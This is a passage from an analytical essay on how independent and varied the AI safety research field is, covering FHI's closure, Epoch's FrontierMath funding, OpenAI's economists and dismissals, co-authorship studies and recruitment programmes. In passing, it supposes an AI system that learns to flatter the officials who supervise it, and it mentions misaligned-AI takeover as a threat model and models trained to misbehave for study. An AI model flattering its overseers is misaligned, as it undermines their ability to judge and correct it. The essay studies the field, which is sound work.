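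Most of these rules are meant to stop outsiders from corrupting the research. They give less protection to an employee who disagrees with the director. They also do little about the fear of offending funders that Cremer and Kemp described, because a researcher at an institute that follows every rule can still avoid criticising the foundation that funds it.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Universities protect disagreement through academic freedom. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's prospects, and its staff did not have to teach. Anders Sandberg, who joined in 2006, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that as FHI grew, researchers could create their own subgroups with wide autonomy.

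Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) used this freedom to develop competing views of advanced AI. While Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote a report proposing that general intelligence could take the form of many AI services, which FHI lists among its key works. Hanson, a research associate, wrote a book about a world in which nobody has built strong AI and people instead run computer copies of human brains. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* lists Hanson's book alongside weekly meetings with DeepMind and a week-long workshop with MIRI. A funder would have had to support several single-theory institutes to get the same variety.

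FHI's researchers had little job security, however. They worked on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimated that FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of them. He defended this as a way to take chances on unusual people, since the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. But it also meant that a director could remove a dissenter by letting their contract run out, so academic freedom protected researchers' writing more than their jobs.

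FHI had more freedom with one funder that made few demands than with several that made specific ones. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. It studied the ethics of human enhancement for a European Union project, and later risk models for Amlin, a reinsurance company. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg recalled that this generous, unrestricted money let FHI expand in whatever direction its staff thought most useful. However, FHI then had more to lose if Open Philanthropy changed its mind.

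Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which hosted the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and much of its 2018 grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blamed "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the account of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, FHI could not expand a forecasting project because the university found it too difficult to accept the donation, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

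Ough also found people who thought FHI was partly responsible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom in his 2021 resignation letter for putting personal research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg accepted that FHI had not put enough effort into university politics. Ough noted that the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable but more conventional body, had survived in the same faculty, which suggests that the bureaucracy alone did not make FHI's closure inevitable.

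In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email that called black people less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation, which concluded that August that Bostrom was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had said the email played no part in the closure and had given a lack of capacity to manage the institute as the reason. Oxford has not contradicted this. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot explain how the decline started.

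None of these complaints concerned FHI's conclusions about AI. The university left FHI's staff free to publish but controlled the institute's hiring and spending. GovAI began at Yale, joined Oxford in 2018 and left in 2021. Sandberg wrote that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. After leaving, it controlled its own administration but had to find a governing board and raise all its own money.

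### Epoch AI and its customers

Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures trends in AI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a test of unpublished mathematics problems that specialists might need hours or days to solve. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test.

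Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

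The arrangement did not prove that the score was false. Epoch planned to keep some problems hidden from OpenAI so that the score could be checked. A model that scored 25% on the shared problems should solve about 12 or 13 of 50 equally difficult hidden ones. If it solved only two or three, it had probably benefited from seeing the shared problems. But secrecy about the arrangement harmed the contributors regardless of the score, because it denied them the choice of whether to work for OpenAI.

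Apollo's rule against fees that depend on results might not have prevented this, since a customer can pay a fixed fee and still insist on secrecy. GovAI's rule covered donations, so it might not have applied to a paid commission, but IAPS's wider ban on funding from for-profit organisations would have applied. Epoch could also have taken the money on condition that everyone who wrote a problem knew who was funding the work.

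The second dispute arose in April 2025, when Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI can learn to do people's jobs, and its stated aim is to automate all work. Some people in AI safety felt betrayed, because donors who worried about AI had helped fund Epoch and build its founders' reputations.

Mechanize's founders had not promised to share the views of Epoch's donors. Epoch had employed people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and some of them started businesses based on their views. An institute that wants honest measurements has good reason to hire people who disagree. It can ask them to declare plans for a company and stay out of related decisions, but it cannot guarantee that they will later use what they learned as its donors would like. GovAI's former fellows have also gone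 to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Mechanize was more controversial because of what it set out to build.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left over the issue. According to Gizmodo, one of them, Tom Cunningham, went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*).

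Soon afterwards, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent staff a memo, which Landymore describes in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Kwon denied that the company should avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the results and "build solutions" as well as publish. A company that causes a problem should help to solve it, but that responsibility does not justify withholding measurements of the problem, which other people would also need in order to solve it.

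Selective publication can mislead even if every published study is honest. Suppose a company's economists complete ten studies, of which five find that AI helps workers and five find that it hurts them. If the company publishes all five favourable studies and only one unfavourable one, readers will see five out of six studies favouring AI. They could detect the problem only if the company announced its studies before it knew the results.

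OpenAI's later work does not settle the dispute. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* explains how its economics team chooses topics, starting from the belief that AI is transformational. In April 2026 the company released a study that put 18% of American jobs at relatively higher near-term risk. Morningstar reported it as a reply to gloomier forecasts, since OpenAI considered reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses even in that group. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. OpenAI was willing to publish about job losses, but the study's main message was reassuring, so it is weak evidence that the company would release an alarming one.

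The reassuring message may also be sincere. Only 11% of leading economists in a University of Chicago survey agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026). A team under no pressure might have reached a similar conclusion. Without access to unpublished work, outsiders cannot distinguish the economists' own judgement from the company's influence.

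The question of independence now affects much of the economics profession. Anthropic has hired the economist Anton Korinek, and Google DeepMind has hired Alex Imas. Exame reports that even fairly junior posts at AI companies can pay $300,000 a year, and that the companies offer better data than universities can. Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, hoped the companies did not want economists only to promote the companies' views. Economists who don't join keep their independence but may not get the data they need to check a company's claims.

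A company can also redirect research without rejecting any papers. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who had worked at FHI, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI spread the staff among other teams and moved the economic research group to another part of the company. Such changes may have ordinary management reasons but, like a refusal to publish, they can end a line of work.

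### Dissent and dismissal in 2026

At Anthropic, the closest cases in 2026 were resignations over the dangers of AI, not over blocked papers. CNN (2026) reported that the former head of its Safeguards Research team left in February with a warning that "the world is in peril". In September Jacob Coxon, who had moved there from OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of playing with people's lives, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Their blunt statements on leaving do not show how freely they could have disagreed if they had stayed. Anthropic's plan to raise the alarm if safety proves impossible depends on current staff being able to publish bad news.

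OpenAI allowed some staff to criticise it openly. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects examples from Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote publicly of being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development.

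OpenAI dismissed all three around the end of September 2026. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and sharing it with an outside safety organisation. They replied in an open letter that they had followed the working norms of the time and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had also told an executive about accidentally opening a sensitive email. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they feared former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

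On 9 October OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the three safety researchers for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the letter described. OpenAI did not say what the breach was. It agreed with the researchers that companies must keep advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

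A company can let staff say that its products are dangerous and still forbid them to show outsiders the evidence. Companies have legitimate secrets, including security flaws that attackers could use. But outside experts can do little with a warning if they cannot see the evidence behind it, so safety researchers need some permitted way to share that evidence.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its employees know only that three outspoken colleagues lost their jobs for a reason they cannot examine. Some will avoid all contact with outside safety groups, even contact the company would have approved. OpenAI could let an arbitrator acceptable to both sides see the confidential evidence and state publicly whether it justified the dismissals.

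## How varied the field is

A field can be more or less varied than the organisations in it, so several researchers have tried to measure how varied AI safety is as a whole. Their results depend on the kind of variety they measure. People in the field might use dozens of methods that all rest on one assumption about the danger, or hold many different assumptions while depending on one donor.

The results also depend on who is counted as part of the field. The broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini proposed includes people who study biased algorithms, and under it the field looks varied. Most of these people would be excluded if AI safety covered only catastrophes.

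### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study fairness, accountability and the harms that AI systems already cause. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often they work with people in AI safety. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model, they selected 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then gave each paper the score

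safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

About 45% of the papers scored 1 (pure safety), 46% scored 0 (pure ethics) and fewer than 10% scored in between (mixed).

They then drew a co-authorship network, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In it, 83.1% of links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. Of safety authors' links, 73.5% were to other safety authors, and of ethics authors' links, 68.2% were to other ethics authors. The overall percentage is higher because a link between the groups counts once in the total but lowers both groups' figures.

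The groups were also further apart than chance would explain. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

The divide is probably less complete than the headline figure suggests. The three percentages are almost exactly consistent with each other if the calculation left out authors with mixed records, who made up 2,328 of the 4,564 in the network, or 51%. About half of the people who publish regularly may therefore have some experience of both subjects, although a few stray keywords could also have put an author in the mixed group.

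Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and concluded that contact between the two groups depends on a few people. The figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the structure of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect almost everyone, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

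Joint papers show who works together but not who reads whom. The data also leave out journals, company reports and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Much AI safety research appears only in these places or on forums, so the network is of little use for studying a group like MIRI.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers with risks that more capable systems might bring. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers all came from two conferences and most of the safety papers from the websites of chosen laboratories and researchers, so the choice of sources may explain part of the contrast.

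They also described "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the groups attend the same meetings but one works on fairness and the other on alignment. This avoids conflict, but problems that involve both can go unstudied. For example, if an AI system learns to flatter the officials who supervise it, an ethics team may see this as an alignment problem, while an alignment team may see it as a problem with the officials.

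### Methods

A dataset published in July 2026 covers more of the field, including organisations that rarely publish at conferences. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, major papers and the founding of organisations, with a source for each. The share of events in foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations and philosophical work on humanity's long-term prospects, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share in technical safety rose to about 60%.

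The percentages exaggerate the decline. The dataset has only nine events for the earlier period, of which six (67%) were in foundations and strategy. For 2024–2026 it has 82 events other than grants, of which about five (6%) were in that category. The number of foundations and strategy events hardly changed, while the number of other events grew. The dataset's compiler also warns that the counts reflect what was collected, which may differ from what happened. The compiler searched the most recent years much more thoroughly than the early ones.

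Recent work uses many methods. The 82 events include 26 in governance, 12 in interpretability, 12 in evaluations, nine in robustness and six involving "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The dataset also records 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, compared with seven in 2025. Many were specialist groups of one to five people, although new organisations do not necessarily bring new assumptions.

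A method can drop off a list of AI safety approaches because it succeeded. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, began partly as safety research. The compiler's search for preprints on this and related methods found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. By then AI companies used reinforcement learning from human feedback routinely, so few people still thought of it as a separate approach to safety.

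Research with human participants remains rare. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Across all disciplines, respondents valued such research more than they practised it. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a study, costing about $300,000, of how people's brains respond to working with AI, but could not run it after losing the grant.

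Respondents also rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks. In Bo and colleagues' statistical model of these ratings, researchers who study AI in its social setting preferred human studies to methods such as automated tests by 0.74 points when a risk was serious and current, while technical researchers preferred them by 0.42. The preference was 0.33 points lower for more distant harms, which left technical researchers almost indifferent, at 0.09, on a serious but distant risk such as human extinction.

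This is partly reasonable, since nobody can run an experiment on extinction. But several plans for preventing it depend on how people behave, for instance on whether supervisors keep checking an AI system that has been right a thousand times in a row. Experiments with volunteers could test that.

Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines least often. Some of the pressure comes from supervisors. One doctoral student's adviser cared mainly about better benchmark scores, so the student planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research while fitting in topics the student thought important. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and people who already liked human studies were more likely to volunteer for interviews. Resistance to such studies may therefore be stronger in the rest of the field.

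### Money and attention

The July 2026 dataset also suggests that money and research effort often go to different subjects. Its compiler compared the number of preprints on each topic with the number its grants would predict:

preprints on the topic / (grants for the topic × the field's average number of preprints per dollar)

Interpretability had about 37 times as many preprints per grant dollar as the field as a whole, with grants of only about $1 million. Governance, agent foundations and research on supervising advanced AI all had fewer preprints per grant dollar than the field overall.

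A high score does not prove that interpretability lacks money, because the grant figures exclude company and investor funding. AI companies pay for much of this research themselves, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company. A governance group with a low score may be spending its grant on advising officials, which produces no preprints, rather than wasting it.

Governments have widened the choice of funders, but private funding remains concentrated, with Coefficient Giving supplying about 70% of private donations in 2025. According to the dataset's compiler, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and a field with one main donor became international and increasingly governmental. But the dataset records only about $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy in total, roughly half of what Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone.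 It also counts some government budgets in full when ministers announce them, before the money is spent.

Having more funders does not guarantee support for unusual theories. The government institutes in the dataset mostly paid for evaluations, robustness and field-building. Field-building is a broad category that covers funds and fellowships as well as large government programmes. Investors also put about $268 million into safety companies, but they expect a return, so they have little reason to back a theory that leads to no product. The new funders might be less interested than the old one in a mathematician's unpopular idea about agents.

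### What researchers believe

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. The interviews covered how human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made.

| Question | Respondents on one side | Respondents on the other |
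|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble today's language models? | 7 said roughly yes | 4 said roughly no |
| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a convincing account of how disaster could happen? | 7 accepted it to some degree | 2 rejected it |
| Will AI improve very suddenly once it can do AI research? | 4 thought this likely | 1 thought it unlikely |
| Is it a good idea to campaign for a pause in AI development? | 3 thought it a bad idea | 1 supported it |

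The numbers do not add up to 17 because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. If seven people expressed a view, the other ten may have agreed, disagreed or never discussed it.

McLean looked for people with different opinions, so the interviews probably contain more disagreement than a random sample would. But everyone McLean approached already took the idea of an existential threat from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews leave out people who think the danger is imaginary. They also leave out MIRI, whose leaders think disaster is the most likely outcome, because nobody from there was available.

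Respondents also criticised their own community. Eight called it too insular, two of them because it had dismissed AI ethics too quickly and two because it had too little contact with universities. Gillian Hadfield, who studies how AI systems could learn society's rules, argued that researchers with technical backgrounds often assume everyone shares a fixed set of "human values". Social scientists would tell them that such norms emerge from people's dealings with one another and keep changing. Anyone who tries to align an AI with human values has to take a position on this, knowingly or not.

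Four respondents thought people relied too much on a few leading thinkers, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. If he is right, interviews will overstate the variety of independent opinion, because people will sincerely present borrowed conclusions as their own. McLean asked respondents to avoid deferring to others, but people cannot do that with beliefs whose origin they have forgotten.

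Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how a community might come to share beliefs in this way. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, lists the four practices they examined: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Each can strengthen the others. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, find a forum where people discuss it, get career advice there and take a job at an AI company. The student's papers then appear on the same forum, where newcomers read them.

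Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, had become one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This is compatible with McLean's results, because people can agree that AI threatens humanity and still argue about how. But a description of the community's institutions cannot show how similar its members' beliefs are. Climate scientists also have textbooks, conferences and prizes, and they may agree because the evidence is good.

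Publication habits also suggest insularity. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at mainstream conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. According to Transformer, the Alignment Forum grants membership only to people who have earned significant trust from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Such a rule keeps the discussion good by the members' standards, but it gives outsiders who disagree with those standards less chance to change them.

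The isolation also wastes effort. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. A reader of *Transformer* thought the isolation also hurt public communication, because people who talk mainly to one another never learn to explain their work to outsiders.

### Independent checks

Researchers who share an assumption are less likely to notice if it is wrong, so outside checks are especially useful in a close-knit field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

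With so few papers, the true rate could be well above zero. When nobody finds any examples in n papers, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval that Navaie used is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For ten papers, the upper limit is 27.8%. If the ten papers are typical, more than a quarter of alignment papers could still contain such a check. A fuller study of at least 30 papers is under way. If it also finds none, the limit will fall to about 11%.

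Navaie classified all the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed. The planned study will use two coders. The test is also hard for a new paper to pass, because other people can usually replicate a result only after it is published, and a paper confirmed later would still have counted as unverified. Navaie also notes that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research, so the result may reflect the habits of computer science more than the insularity of AI safety.

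The papers did better at discussing their remaining risks or limitations, which nine of the ten did seriously. But authors can list only the weaknesses they see, and someone with different assumptions might see others.

### Attempts to recruit people with different starting points

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, started Refine, a three-month paid programme for people who might develop their own approaches to alignment. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* explains that many such people stayed out of the field because they assumed they needed to master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning, although a lot of good theoretical work uses only basic mathematics. Newcomers also got almost no feedback, because it came mainly from asking other researchers, and they did not know any.

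Refine's organiser wanted to produce researchers with radically different agendas, but *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants became one. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were fairly close to established approaches, and one was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the programme.

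The organiser blamed recruitment first. Conjecture had advertised Refine on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and for the rationalist community around LessWrong, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. The organiser also thought the programme should have spent more time surveying existing research and finding holes in people's models of the problem.

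Refine was a small trial with a difficult aim. If each participant had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five did. Three months is also very short, and participants had to invent a new method rather than choose between two known ones, as Kitcher's chemists could.

PIBBSS, a research fellowship, brought together people from a wider range of disciplines, but *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that it struggled to recruit from the fields most distant from alignment, such as the social sciences. Refine held no second round, but PIBBSS continued, and EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* lists a review of its 2024 fellowship and a call for 2025 applicants.

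Larger training programmes have a different purpose. MATS matches each newcomer with an established researcher, which passes on existing skills well but makes it harder to start from new premises. In 2022 a commenter on the Refine review observed that MATS had recruited almost entirely from people already connected to effective altruism, rationalism or AI safety. Applications to MATS have since increased about twentyfold in three years, but if its organisers prefer applicants who have already worked in AI safety, the people they select may be no more varied than before.

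Refine's organiser also came to doubt its aim. Training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to someone else, and the organiser decided to pursue a plan for working on that question instead. This is sensible for one person with a promising idea but riskier for a whole field. Established researchers usually think their own ideas are promising, and if they all made the same choice, nobody would look for people who disagree.

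### When agreement follows the evidence

The evidence that AI safety is narrow is strongest for its recruitment and sources of donations. Its methods are more varied, although most are computational. Its basic assumptions are the hardest to assess, because none of these studies surveyed a representative sample of researchers about their beliefs.

Even if researchers hold similar views, they may have good reasons. Evan Hubinger, who once worked at MIRI, told McLean that theory was the best option when there were no capable general-purpose models to study, and that experiments became the better choice once such models arrived. On this account, the field moved away from agent foundations because researchers now had models they could experiment on.

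Hubinger's career supports the argument, because someone who had spent years on theory had little to gain from admitting that experiments had become more useful. A student who joins the field today and runs experiments provides much weaker evidence, because they may never have seriously considered anything else. A survey could separate these cases by asking people what they used to believe and what changed their minds.

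Another of McLean's respondents, Daniel Filan, thought fashion might explain part of the agreement. After the success of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, many people expected the first general AI to resemble it. When language models became the exciting technology, people expected general AI to resemble those instead. Filan suspected that they were making the same mistake. Language models have improved greatly since that interview, which makes their central place in safety research easier to justify.

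Researchers can tell from that progress which systems to study, but they can tell much less about how those systems might cause a catastrophe. Someone who fears a sudden takeover and someone who fears a slow loss of human influence can both study language models and point to the same rapid progress. If most researchers came to expect a takeover, it would matter whether experiments had persuaded them or they had held that belief before they entered the field.

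Researchers sometimes change course. In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the method whose popularity Hendrycks had attributed to the opinions of a few leaders and grantmakers. Other groups continued with it. This split would be less likely if everyone in the field followed the same leaders.
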